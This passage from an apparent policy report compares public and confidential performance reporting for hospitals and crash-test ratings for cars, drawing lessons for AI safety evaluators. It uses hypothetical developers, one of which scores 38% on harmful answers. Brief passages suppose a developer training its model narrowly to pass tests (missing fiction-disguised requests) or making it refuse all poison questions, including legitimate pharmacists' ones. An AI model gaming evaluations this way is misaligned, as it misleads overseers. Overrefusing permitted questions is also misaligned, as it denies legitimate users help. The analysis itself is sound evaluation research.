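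In early 1999 the Cleveland Clinic, one of America's best-known hospitals, pulled out of the report-card programme along with its affiliates. "The biggest issue really is that nobody used it," its chairman of health affairs, John Clough, says in *Cleveland Clinic, related hospitals pull out of report-card project* (1999). He said the Clinic would stop spending $2 million a year on the data and measure its own care instead. The Clinic had also complained for years that the risk adjustment was unfair to hospitals that received the sickest patients from elsewhere, but the programme tested extra variables and found that they didn't change the results. Clough said the Clinic would probably have stayed if risk adjustment had been the only problem.

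The employers were suspicious. Patrick Casey, who ran a coalition of about 70 local companies that bought health care, said "you would suspect that there are other reasons involved". The programme had been about to publish death rates for the 30 days after patients left hospital. The Clinic said it would not publish its own measurements until it knew the method was valid.

There is little sign that the Clinic left because it performed poorly. It had stayed through almost six years of public reports, and neither Clough nor Casey said that it had scored badly. Relias Media's *Physicians use 'consumer guide' to improve quality* says the Clinic ran its own patient surveys partly to raise its satisfaction scores in the programme. But Harper writes that the reports caused anxiety both at below-average hospitals and at those whose results didn't match their public image. A famous hospital might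 be more upset by a rating of "as expected" than an obscure one would be by a worse rating, and an AI developer that advertises itself as the safest could react the same way.

Clough's claim that nobody used the reports has some support. *Publishing hospital mortality rates does not necessarily affect market share*, from the US government health research agency AHRQ, summarises a study of 30 hospitals in the region from 1991 to 1997. None of the hospitals the programme identified as poor performers lost a contract because of it. The five with the highest death rates lost an average of 0.6% of market share, a change small enough to be due to chance. Poor performers therefore had little commercial reason to leave, so fear of losing customers is a less likely explanation for the programme's troubles.

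The effects soon reached the 18 remaining hospitals, 16 of which had used the programme to supply data to the national body that accredits hospitals. By March 1999 the programme had cut its staff and its directors were considering whether to dissolve it. It did not survive, and Clough later co-wrote an article titled *Cleveland Health Quality Choice was a failure, not a martyr*.

The Clinic left another voluntary scheme in 2011, when it stopped giving infection data to the Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation. According to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Cleveland Clinic changes approach to quality reporting* (2011), officials said they were concentrating on similar government-run databases.

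The Clinic did leave the Cleveland programme, but this doesn't show that publication caused it to leave. Its complaints about cost and usefulness could have led it to leave a confidential programme too. The case is better evidence that voluntary programmes are fragile when they depend on a few large members. An evaluator with four participants would have the same weakness under any publication rule.

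### Bypass surgery in California

California first invited hospitals to report their results for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries, and later made reporting mandatory. California Healthline's *New Report Examines Patient Outcomes for Coronary Bypass Surgery at Hospitals Statewide* describes an early voluntary report on surgery results from 1997 and 1998. It covered 79 hospitals, which performed about 70% of the state's bypass operations.

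A later report covered 2000 to 2002, when 77 of the 121 eligible hospitals took part. California Healthline's *State Report Examines Hospitals' Performance on Cardiac Bypass Procedures* gives a death rate of 2.61% at hospitals that took part and 3.35% at those that didn't. If participants still performed 70% of the operations, the combined rate would have been about 2.8%. The voluntary figures therefore made bypass surgery in California look a little safer than it was.

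This gap shows that weaker hospitals were more likely to be absent, but not that publication kept them away. The busiest hospitals tended to have the best results, and they could probably spare staff for the paperwork more easily. Differences between patients might also explain some of the gap. And some poor performers did take part, since nine of the 77 participating hospitals had death rates significantly worse than expected even after risk adjustment.

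Participation became compulsory in 2003, and a hospital could then keep its results out of the public reports only by giving up bypass surgery. Romano, Marcin and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Mandatory Public Reporting on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft*, found no sign that hospitals with high death rates lost patients faster than others. Hospitals also did not abandon the operation in large numbers over the longer run. According to *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft*, the ratings published by HCAI, the state's health information department, 119 hospitals performed it in 2022–2023, almost as many as the 121 twenty years earlier.

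Individual surgeons could leave more easily. In July 2007 California published results for each surgeon by name, and Romano and colleagues counted how many in each group stopped performing bypass surgery in the state.

| State's rating of the surgeon | Surgeons | Stopped operating in California |
|---|---|---|
| High death rate | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Neither high nor low | 332 | 85 (26%) |
| Low death rate | 4 | 0 |

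If the high-mortality surgeons had left at the same rate as the middle group, about three of the 12 would have gone, so publication might explain one extra departure. Many surgeons had another reason to stop, because the rate of bypass surgery in California fell by about 40% between 2003 and 2007, mostly before hospitals had seen any results from the compulsory programme. High-mortality surgeons who carried on seem to have lost more work than others, but Romano and colleagues ran no formal statistical tests.

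Hospitals might also have protected their ratings by turning away the riskiest patients. Romano and colleagues looked for this by calculating how many deaths would be expected from the patients' condition, and found no clear trend. AI developers might find it easier to avoid a compulsory test in a similar way, because if the law covered only models on sale, a developer could keep its riskiest model for internal use.

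### Hospitals that stay in a registry but don't publish

Some medical registries collect results from every member and let each one decide whether to publish. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons does this for heart surgery, and the American Heart Association does it for strokes. In the stroke registry, a hospital that chooses not to publish its results still has its care measured, much like the health plans that sent their scores only to the NCQA.

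Mullen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes*, studied 2,423 hospitals in the stroke registry. The association announced voluntary publication in August 2019, and about 65% of the hospitals had opted in by June 2021. Better performers were more likely to opt in. Some 80% of hospitals that had won the registry's gold award for 2018, the year before publication began, did so, compared with 42% of those that had won no award. After adjusting for size, region, ownership and other characteristics, the researchers found that hospitals with a gold or silver award had more than triple the odds of opting in.

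The awards came before publication, so publication can't have caused that difference in quality. Good hospitals volunteered to publish and weaker ones didn't, which is evidence that weaker hospitals stay out of public reporting, not that they leave once results are public. The weaker hospitals weren't necessarily bad. Patients received all the recommended treatments that the registry checked in 95.2% of cases at hospitals that published and 92.3% at those that didn't. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital was about the same in both groups.

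Mullen and colleagues point out that a hospital can look below average in the public figures and still be better than many that published nothing. Similarly, if Elm stays out of a ranking, customers may avoid Dogwood and choose Elm, the only developer that is worse.

The 841 hospitals that stayed in the registry without publishing are the more relevant group for AI evaluators, because they show that an evaluator can offer a private option and still collect results from organisations that don't publish them. But some of these hospitals may not have got round to opting in, so their choice isn't evidence that they would have left if publication had been compulsory.

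A small reward also seems to have increased participation. In autumn 2019 *US News & World Report*, which ranks American hospitals, announced that hospitals that published their stroke results would get credit for transparency in its next ranking. Participation more than doubled afterwards. It might have grown anyway because the programme was new, but all 48 registry hospitals in the magazine's top 50 for neurology opted in, publishing more in order to rank well.

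Hospitals that refuse to report publicly may lose few referrals as a result. Mullen and colleagues cite a survey of referring doctors about the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' public reports on surgery for congenital heart disease. Of the doctors who answered, 83% thought public reporting was important, but 92% said the results would rarely or never outweigh other factors when they chose where to send a patient.

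### When refusing costs money

Under a 2003 law, Medicare took 0.4 percentage points off the annual payment increase of any hospital that didn't submit data on ten measures of care. For a hospital that received $50 million a year from Medicare, the penalty would have been about $200,000. Nearly all eligible hospitals then reported, far more than had joined an earlier voluntary scheme, even though the government published the results by name.

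So if publication put hospitals off, a fairly small sum was enough to overcome their reluctance. The choice of measures probably helped too, because they mostly recorded whether staff gave standard treatments, such as aspirin after a heart attack, which a hospital could improve more easily than its death rate. Hospitals might have resisted more if Medicare had started by publishing death rates.

A financial penalty doesn't get every provider to report its results. *In Search of Hospice Information* examines the quality scores that Medicare publishes for hospices, which care for dying patients. For-profit hospices were less likely than nonprofit ones to have published scores. The paper also cites research in which hospices that chose not to submit data had lower nurse staffing. It raises the concern that some for-profit hospices deliberately withhold results that would make them look bad,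 even though this loses them money.

The hospice evidence again shows only that weaker organisations are more likely to be absent, because it doesn't follow any hospice from private to public reporting. But it suggests a limit to using money instead of confidentiality to get organisations to take part. If a government made named safety tests a condition of its contracts, Dogwood might well agree in order to keep the business, but Elm might decide that losing the contracts was better than letting everyone see its 38%.

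## Do poor performers improve when only they see their results? Evidence from hospitals

Suppose Elm agrees to a test on condition that nobody else sees the result. The public then gains only if Elm acts to improve its 38% result. Researchers have followed hospitals that received their results privately, and others that saw theirs published in the newspaper, to find out what they did next.

Before-and-after comparisons tend to make any programme look more effective than it is. Surgery has become safer almost everywhere, so a hospital's death rate would probably have fallen even if nobody had measured it. Hospitals with the worst results have also often been unlucky. If a hospital would normally have 8 deaths a year and has 12, its rate will probably fall the next year even if the staff change nothing. Studies that compare hospitals under different rules over the same period therefore deserve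 more weight.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, an employers' cooperative in Madison, Wisconsin, published a safety report on 24 local hospitals. The Alliance used state records of deaths and complications to rate each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected in areas such as heart and maternity care. The report listed the hospitals in order of performance. It went out with the local newspaper, and employers mailed copies to their workers.

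Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, tested this in an experiment. They randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. About nine months after the public report came out, they asked these hospitals and the ones in the public report what they were doing to improve. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) then examined the hospitals' results over the two years after publication. Most of the low scores were in maternity care.

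| Maternity care | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities, out of seven (all hospitals) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low scorers working to reduce haemorrhage after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers still "worse than expected" two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

Low-scoring hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their own maternity results as those in the public report, but far fewer of them acted. Two years later, about a third of the hospitals with private reports had left the bottom band, roughly the same share as among low scorers that received no report. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, a study of performance measurement in the UK, treats the experiment as a test of whether hospitals fix problems simply because they learn about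 them. If learning about a problem were a strong motive to fix it, the private reports should have worked as well as the public one.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The 24 hospitals in the public report weren't chosen at random, and the Alliance's earlier work may have made them more responsive. The hospitals reported their own improvement activities. The private reports also contained less information about how other hospitals had done, so the two groups differed in more than publicity.

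In a second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, hospitals with public reports and those with private reports improved by almost the same amount, and both groups improved more than hospitals with no report. Hibbard and colleagues attributed the small difference between public and private reports to one large hospital in the public group whose rating had fallen. When they excluded it, the public group improved most, but this is weak evidence because they excluded an awkward case after seeing the results. The evidence that public reports lead to more improvement than private ones is therefore fairly good for low-scoring hospitals but doubtful for the average hospital.

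### Reputation without lost customers

The public report didn't work by causing patients to leave low-rated hospitals. Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no such shift. Most local doctors practised at only one hospital, so switching hospitals usually meant switching doctors too.

But people did remember which hospitals had done badly. Before publication, 40% of the residents surveyed correctly named a low-rated hospital. Just afterwards, 63% of those who had seen or heard about the report did so, and two years later 46% still could. As hospital managers had expected, the report affected their hospitals' public image but not their market share. An AI developer might likewise respond to a bad result even if none of its customers leave.

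The hospitals in the public report resented it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their staff rated its validity at 2.1 on average, compared with 2.6 at hospitals with private reports, and the hospitals with the lowest maternity scores were the most dismissive. Yet most of those low-scoring hospitals acted on the results, so an AI developer that complains its ranking is unfair may still be fixing its model.

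These hospitals couldn't avoid the report, because the Alliance worked from state records. Where a test needs consent, publication might drive some low scorers away, so it has to prompt enough of the others to act to make up for that. As a rough estimate from the haemorrhage figures, 27% of low scorers would act if all of them accepted a private report. If the results were public, 88% of those that stayed would act, along with perhaps 9% of those that left. Publication would then lead more low scorers to act as long as at least 23% of them stayed. This figure rests on only 34 hospitals, and the ones that stayed would probably not be the worst, but it suggests that publication could lose many participants and still prompt more low scorers to act than private reports would.

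### A randomised trial in Ontario

*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomised trial of hospitals in Ontario, Canada. The researchers published results for half the hospitals in January 2004 and for the other half in September 2005, and measured the care in both groups between those dates. All 86 eligible hospital organisations agreed to take part in a trial that would publish their results, although a few later dropped out for lack of resources. The published results covered only whether patients received recommended care, such as aspirin soon after a heart attack, and not how many died.

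Early publication made little difference to care for heart attacks or heart failure. Hospitals in the early group followed the heart attack recommendations more often, by 1.5 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1). For heart failure the difference was 0.6 points.

The trial compares hospitals that had both feedback and publicity with hospitals that had neither, because the later group had not yet received its own figures. It therefore doesn't compare public with private results, and its disappointing outcome is evidence against both feedback and publicity.

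But the trial may have underestimated the effect. The first results reached an estimated 12 million Canadians through the news, and some hospitals in the later group started improving their care because of the coverage. Also, the most recent patients in the January 2004 report had been treated almost three years earlier, so a hospital could reasonably say it had changed since then.

More hospitals in the early group did report starting projects to improve heart attack care, 73% compared with 47%. Many focused on a few of the 12 measures, so an average over all of them could easily miss the effect. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 11.7% to 9.8% in the early group and stayed at 12.2% in the later one. After adjustment, the difference was 2.5 percentage points, or 25 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. This would be a large benefit if real, but it may be due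 to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 4.9 points and deaths were one of many secondary outcomes.

Hibbard and colleagues suggest that most public reports fail because readers can't easily see who did well and who did badly. The Ontario report covered 18 measures, which may have made the worst hospitals hard to spot. In an earlier paper, Hibbard and colleagues predicted that hospitals would vigorously oppose any report that made good and bad performance obvious, but thought such a report might be what motivates them to improve. If that is right, an evaluator that promises not to rank developers gives up much of the pressure that publication creates, even if it still publishes detailed results for each named developer.

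### Heart surgeons who visited each other

The best-known example of improvement without published results comes from northern New England. In 1986 the federal government published the death rates of Medicare patients at about 5,500 hospitals. Managed Care's *Cardiologists Call Collaboration Heart of Effort To Improve Care* reports that many doctors were angry because the figures didn't adjust for differences between patients. In response, heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed a group in 1987 to collect better data themselves.

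Iribarne, Leavitt and colleagues (2020) recount in *The 30-Year Influence of a Regional Consortium on Quality Improvement* that after about 3,000 bypass operations, adjusted death rates still differed, ranging from 2.3% to 5.7% between hospitals and from 2.2% to 9.3% between surgeons.

In 1990 and 1991 the group gave all 23 heart surgeons in the three states their results, trained staff in methods for improving care, and sent teams to watch how other hospitals worked. O'Connor, Plume and colleagues (1996), in *A regional intervention to improve the hospital mortality*, found that among the next 6,488 patients, 74 fewer died than expected, a fall of 24%.

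The group still doesn't publish its results. Three times a year, each hospital receives a report with figures for the region, for hospitals and for individual surgeons. The report identifies surgeons by code, and they know only their own codes, so they can see how they compare with others without knowing who the others are. O'Connor, one of the group's leaders, told Managed Care that "blame only yields denial". The members also meet three times a year to discuss the results.

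The death rate after bypass surgery in the region fell from 3.4% in 1987–1999 to 1.8% in 2012–2017, even though patients became sicker. But the national rate was also 1.8% in 2017. Iribarne and colleagues say their figures don't prove the group caused the fall, and they can't tell which of its early measures helped.

Massachusetts gives a stronger reason for doubt. It had no statewide reporting of surgical results in the early 1990s, yet Ghali, Ash and colleagues found in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* that its adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994. Death rates fell by similar amounts in northern New England and New York. Surgeons in Massachusetts may have learned from their neighbours, but much of the improvement in northern New England would probably have happened without the group.

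### Confidential reports on their own

The American College of Surgeons runs a much larger confidential programme, the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), which had 492 hospitals by 2013. Trained reviewers record what happens to patients in the 30 days after surgery. Twice a year, each hospital receives a report that compares its deaths and complications with the number expected for its patients. The report also shows which tenth of the participating hospitals the hospital falls into. This is much like an AI evaluator privately telling Elm that it came last of five.

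Two early studies found that surgical results improved at hospitals in the American College of Surgeons' programme, but neither compared them with hospitals outside it. *Does surgical quality improve in the American College of Surgeons* (Hall, Hamilton and colleagues, 2009) found that 66% of 118 participating hospitals reduced their adjusted death rates between 2006 and 2007, and 82% reduced their complication rates. The hospitals that started worst were the most likely to improve, as would be expected from luck alone. *Improved Surgical Outcomes for ACS NSQIP Hospitals Over Time* (2016) found that, over a longer period, complications fell by about 3% a year at hospitals that had taken part for at least three years.

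Two studies in 2015 compared hospitals that took part in a surgical quality program with hospitals that didn't, and neither found a benefit. MDedge's *Hospital participation in surgical quality program results in minimal improvements* describes both. Osborne and colleagues compared 263 participating hospitals with 526 similar ones over ten years. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 4.6% to 4.2% at participating hospitals and from 4.9% to 4.6% at the others. Three years after a hospital joined, its patients' risk of death was 4% lower than the general trend would predict, but the confidence interval ran from 11% lower to 3% higher. Etzioni and colleagues studied about 345,000 hospital stays at 113 academic hospitals and also found no significant difference.

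The American College of Surgeons objected that both studies relied on insurance claims, which it called inaccurate for measuring complications. The objection is fair for the findings on infections, which a hospital may not record in its bills, but less convincing for deaths, which are much harder to miss.

Osborne and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have read their reports and done nothing, or tried remedies that didn't work. Mayo Clinic's *Surgical Metrics Do Not Provide a Clear Path to Improvement*, which describes Etzioni's study, also suggests that it is hard to turn a report into changes in care.

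*Change in Adverse Events After Enrollment* (Montroy, Breau and colleagues, 2016) compared hospitals that only monitored their NSQIP reports with those that also started a formal programme to fix a problem. At hospitals that only monitored, infections near the surface of the wound fell by 19%, but infections around the internal organs didn't fall. At hospitals with a programme to prevent infections, both kinds fell by 40% or more. The programmes mostly consisted of simple steps, such as keeping patients warm and giving antibiotics at the right time.

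These were before-and-after studies, and hospitals whose programmes failed may never have published their results, so the true gap is probably smaller. The gap is still consistent with the two larger studies. A hospital can learn from a confidential report where its problem is, but many hospitals apparently need more than that to solve it.

### New York's published death rates

New York State began collecting and releasing information on deaths after bypass surgery in 1989, and it has published results for named hospitals and surgeons. By 1992 the adjusted death rate had fallen by 41%, a figure supporters of public reporting often cite. But Massachusetts achieved a 35% reduction between 1990 and 1992 without publishing anything.

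Other comparisons are more favourable to New York. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* describes a study of Medicare patients in which deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* later found lower death rates in regions that either published results or had a formal regional programme. New Jersey, the only region to start its programme between 1994 and 1999, was the only one where the death rate fell significantly in those years. But this study put public and confidential programmes in the same group, so it can't show which kind worked better. Iribarne and colleagues cite a 1998 study that found equally low death rates among Medicare patients in New York and northern New England, so a confidential programme with visits and training may match a public one.

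### Turning away the sickest patients

A surgeon can also lower a published death rate by refusing dangerous cases. Suppose a surgeon has 95 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 5 very sick ones, each with a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 2.9%. If the surgeon turns away the five sickest, it falls to 2%, although the surgeon is no better at operating. Risk adjustment is meant to remove this advantage, but it works only if the statistical model estimates those five patients' risk accurately. If it puts their risk at 10%, a surgeon who accepts them will look worse than one who doesn't.

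Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is more information better?*, found evidence that after New York and Pennsylvania published hospitals' results, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments instead. Publication also helped match patients to hospitals suited to their needs. But the researchers concluded that, at least in the short run, publication increased the use of medical resources and worsened patients' health overall, with the sickest suffering most.

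The study that California Healthline describes is more reassuring. It found that elderly New Yorkers who had heart attacks became more likely to have bypass surgery after publication began, and that the share of residents who went to another state for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Both studies could be right, since the total number of operations can rise while the sickest patients get fewer of them.

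AI developers could respond in a similar way. Elm could lower its 38% by making its model refuse all questions about poisons, including those from hospital pharmacists. A test of harmless requests would detect this only if it included questions like the pharmacists'. Elm has much less reason to refuse such questions if its results are private, which is an advantage of confidentiality.

The evidence on whether people use published results is also mixed. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a systematic review of research from 2000 to 2020, includes a New York study in which surgeons with higher death rates had 7% to 8% lower odds of being chosen. A Pennsylvania study in the same review found that publication had no effect on referrals to surgeons with high or low death rates.

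### What an AI evaluator could copy

NSQIP measures hospitals repeatedly and tells them how they compare, yet its members have improved no faster than other hospitals, so repeated measurement and feedback don't seem to be enough. The surgeons in northern New England had both, but they also visited one another's hospitals, trained their staff and met regularly to discuss what to change. Michigan's heart surgeons do something similar, with visits to hospitals whose death rates stay above average. Nobody has tested the visits separately, but practical help is the most likely reason some confidential programmes do better than others.

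An AI evaluator can repeat its measurements more easily than a hospital programme can, because it can send the same kinds of requests to every new model instead of waiting years for enough patients. Its results also depend less on luck. With 500 requests, Elm's 38% has a margin of error of about four points, so a fall to 15% on a similar test would be a real improvement.

The evaluator can also tell Elm how it compares with the other developers without naming them. And it can give Elm the 190 harmful answers, which are more useful to Elm for finding the fault than a complication rate is to a hospital. Elm could start by checking whether most came from one kind of request.

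Peer visits would be much harder to arrange among AI developers, which compete for the same customers around the world, than among the surgeons, who worked in different towns across three states. Elm's engineers would learn most from seeing how Alder built its safeguards, but Alder has little reason to show them. As Cotra noted, companies have found it very difficult to share such details privately. An evaluator that works with both companies could pass on some of what it has learned, but only if Alder agrees or the method is already widely known.

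Practical help won't do much unless Elm also thinks the problem is worth fixing. A surgeon sees the patients who die, but Elm may never hear about the people harmed by its model's answers. Even in Wisconsin, only about a quarter of the low-scoring hospitals that received private reports were working to prevent haemorrhages.

Publication can provide some of that motive even in a confidential programme. The surgeons in northern New England started their programme because the government had published death rates they thought were unfair. If someone else is already ranking Elm's public chatbot, Elm may have more reason to act on a private report about the systems outsiders can't see.

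## Crash-test ratings: publishing results without the maker's consent

Hospitals and health plans could avoid publication when they controlled their own data. A carmaker has no such control, because anyone can buy one of its cars, crash it and publish the result. Three organisations do this on a large scale: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a US government agency; the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American insurers; and Euro NCAP, a European body backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups.

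### How the testers get their cars

NHTSA began its New Car Assessment Program in 1978, after a 1972 law required it to tell consumers how well different cars protect people in a crash. The agency chooses models that it expects to sell well or that have been redesigned, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. NHTSA buys the basic version of each model from ordinary dealerships and sends it to contractors to crash. In the 2004 financial year, it ran 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests on a budget of $7.7 million.

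A car's rating carries over to the next year if its design hasn't changed much, so NHTSA can cover most new cars with few tests. It chose only 37 vehicles from the 2025 model year, but with its earlier ratings these covered about 87% of the new fleet. The other 13% are unrated because NHTSA didn't choose to test them, not because their makers refused, so the results avoid the selection bias that distorts voluntary programmes.

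IIHS buys its cars from dealers too. Euro NCAP's members each pay for tests of at least one model a year. According to *The Car Selection Explained*, Euro NCAP needs up to four cars for each assessment and buys them anonymously if the model is already on sale. It gives the maker the cars' identification numbers only after the cars reach the laboratory.

Makers hold some information that Euro NCAP wants, such as technical details and predicted results. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), if a member is paying for the test and the maker doesn't supply this information, the car gets no score for that part of the assessment, so withholding it counts against the car.

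### Named cars, broad grades

All three organisations publish results by make and model. NHTSA awards one to five stars for each type of crash and for the car overall. IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Euro NCAP publishes an overall star rating and coloured diagrams showing how well the car protected each part of the dummy's body.

NHTSA used to publish numerical injury scores and introduced broad star grades after Congress asked for something clearer. The grades didn't have to be broad to attract weaker makers, because the testers don't need makers' consent. Stars can also mislead. GAO reports a consumer group's concern that buyers may take three stars as a good safety rating, since most people would be quite happy with a three-star hotel.

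Broad grades also hide differences that might be due to chance. GAO's *Highway Safety* warned that two cars might rank in a different order if they were tested again, and repeating a crash test is expensive because each one destroys a car.

Ratings lose their value once nearly every car gets the top one. By 2005 most cars had four or five stars from NHTSA, and GAO said this gave makers little incentive to improve further. Testers have responded with harder tests. In 2021, for example, IIHS introduced a side test that involves 82% more energy than the old one.

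### The Rover 100 and the "impossible" fourth star

Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, for seven small cars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* lists the scores, out of a maximum of four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100 got one.

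The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) recalls carmakers' complaint that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass the tests. They also said no car could earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so five months later. This made the other makers' excuse hard to repeat. It isn't evidence that publication had improved cars, because five months is too short to redesign one and Volvo must already have been building a safer car.

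The Rover 100 fared worst. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* reports that the car's sales collapsed and that Rover stopped selling it six months after the results came out. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* also says the rating put buyers off. The four cars with two stars stayed on sale, though, so a mediocre rating was evidently much less damaging than being the only car with the lowest rating. Elm would be in the Rover's position if an evaluator published the five developers' results. Car buyers could also switch more easily than the patients in Wisconsin could.

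Makers' attitudes changed over the following years. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, according to the European Commission's *Car safety*. Sceptics then suggested the standard was too severe for very small cars, until the Renault Modus met it in 2004. Makers increasingly treated five stars as the goal for every new model, and the AA says they now help develop new tests.

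Most of this history comes from Euro NCAP's supporters, who have reason to tell it as a success. It still counts against the idea that AI developers will cooperate only if evaluators promise not to embarrass them. Carmakers came to cooperate with an organisation that publishes their worst results by name, probably because they couldn't stop the tests and wanted some influence over them.

### Whether the ratings predict injuries

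A crash rating is useful only if highly rated cars protect people better on real roads. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues studied 202,360 two-car crashes reported by the Swedish police and 57,863 injuries reported by emergency care centres. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was 40% lower. The estimate for deaths is less certain, with a margin of error of 16 percentage points.

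American studies also find that better-rated cars are safer. According to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011), drivers of cars rated good in the institute's side test were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The study adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. It included only cars with side airbags, so the airbags alone can't explain the difference.

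The evidence on frontal crashes is less precise. Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found that in head-on crashes a driver's odds of dying were about 74% lower in a car rated good than in one rated poor, but the confidence limits ran from 28% to 91%. Across all crashes between two similar vehicles, the difference was 34% and could have been due to chance.

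These are averages, and Lie and Tingvall caution in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks* (2002) that the link may be weaker for individual models. It may also be weaker for some drivers. In *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* (2022), Fu and Lee studied 14,762 drivers in two-vehicle crashes in Maryland. More stars meant a lower risk of serious injury for most men, but for women the benefit averaged only about 5% and varied widely. NHTSA's frontal test still puts a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and a smaller female dummy in the passenger seat.

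Cars have improved since the tests began. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, about half of the vehicles in its first frontal test in 1995 were rated marginal or poor, and virtually all have been rated good since the 2013 model year. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimate in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* that the improvements saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had never risen.

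Makers might have improved their cars anyway, which weakens this estimate. Schumacher and colleagues, who work for IIHS, made some allowance for seat belts, airbags and electronic stability control, but they acknowledge that federal rules and NHTSA's own tests may also deserve some of the credit. They cite an NHTSA estimate that half a century of vehicle safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019 alone. NHTSA attributed most of those to compulsory standards, which supports compulsion at least as well as it supports ratings.

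### The side that nobody tested

IIHS's small-overlap test is a better way to separate the effect of testing from general progress, because many makers improved the tested side of their cars more than the other.

IIHS began its small overlap front test in 2012 to imitate a crash in which the front corner of a car hits a tree or a pole. The car travels at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that overlaps only the outer 25% of its width, missing the main structures designed to absorb a crash. At first IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, since every car has a driver but the passenger seat is often empty. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that about 10% of the first vehicles tested were rated good and 40% were rated poor.

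Makers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. IIHS had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that meant they could fix more models sooner.

IIHS then ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating. Its *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results.

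| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Did the two sides look alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Yes |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | No |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | No |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's passenger side than into its driver's side, and the door came open. The difference was 10 inches in the Rogue, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Engineers couldn't have found every problem by looking under the bumper covers, because the Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides, although their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side only.

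The passenger's side gives a rough idea of how the driver's side would have performed without the test, because both sides had the same maker, went on sale in the same year and faced the same federal rules. The comparison is imperfect because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also strengthen the driver's side, and the differences in the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be chance. It also can't separate the effect of testing from the effect of publishing the result. But a gap of 13 inches is hard to explain unless the test changed what Toyota built.

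The same evidence shows how narrowly makers can respond to a test. Euro NCAP and IIHS publish their test methods, so makers know what to prepare for. An AI developer could similarly train its model to refuse plain requests for dangerous information but neglect the same requests disguised as fiction. The developer might do this without intending to cheat, just by spending its safety budget on what the test measures.

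IIHS also crashed a RAV4 and a CR-V on the passenger's side in its older moderate-overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, and found little difference between the sides. This didn't surprise IIHS, because countries that drive on the left run a similar test on the other side. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test. Several evaluators with different methods may therefore leave fewer gaps than one evaluator whose test everyone prepares for.

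IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in the first official round had a structure rated marginal or poor. Midsize cars are a different class from SUVs, so the result doesn't show that makers had already fixed their SUVs. By 2023, though, virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

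Closing the gap may have saved relatively few people so far. Schumacher and colleagues credit the passenger-side test with saving about 185 lives by 2024, compared with 24,920 for the moderate-overlap test, which started much earlier. Some makers also respond slowly. IIHS announced only in March 2026, in its *News releases*, that the four-door Jeep Wrangler now stays upright in the driver-side small-overlap test, ending a longstanding problem.

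### When the maker pays

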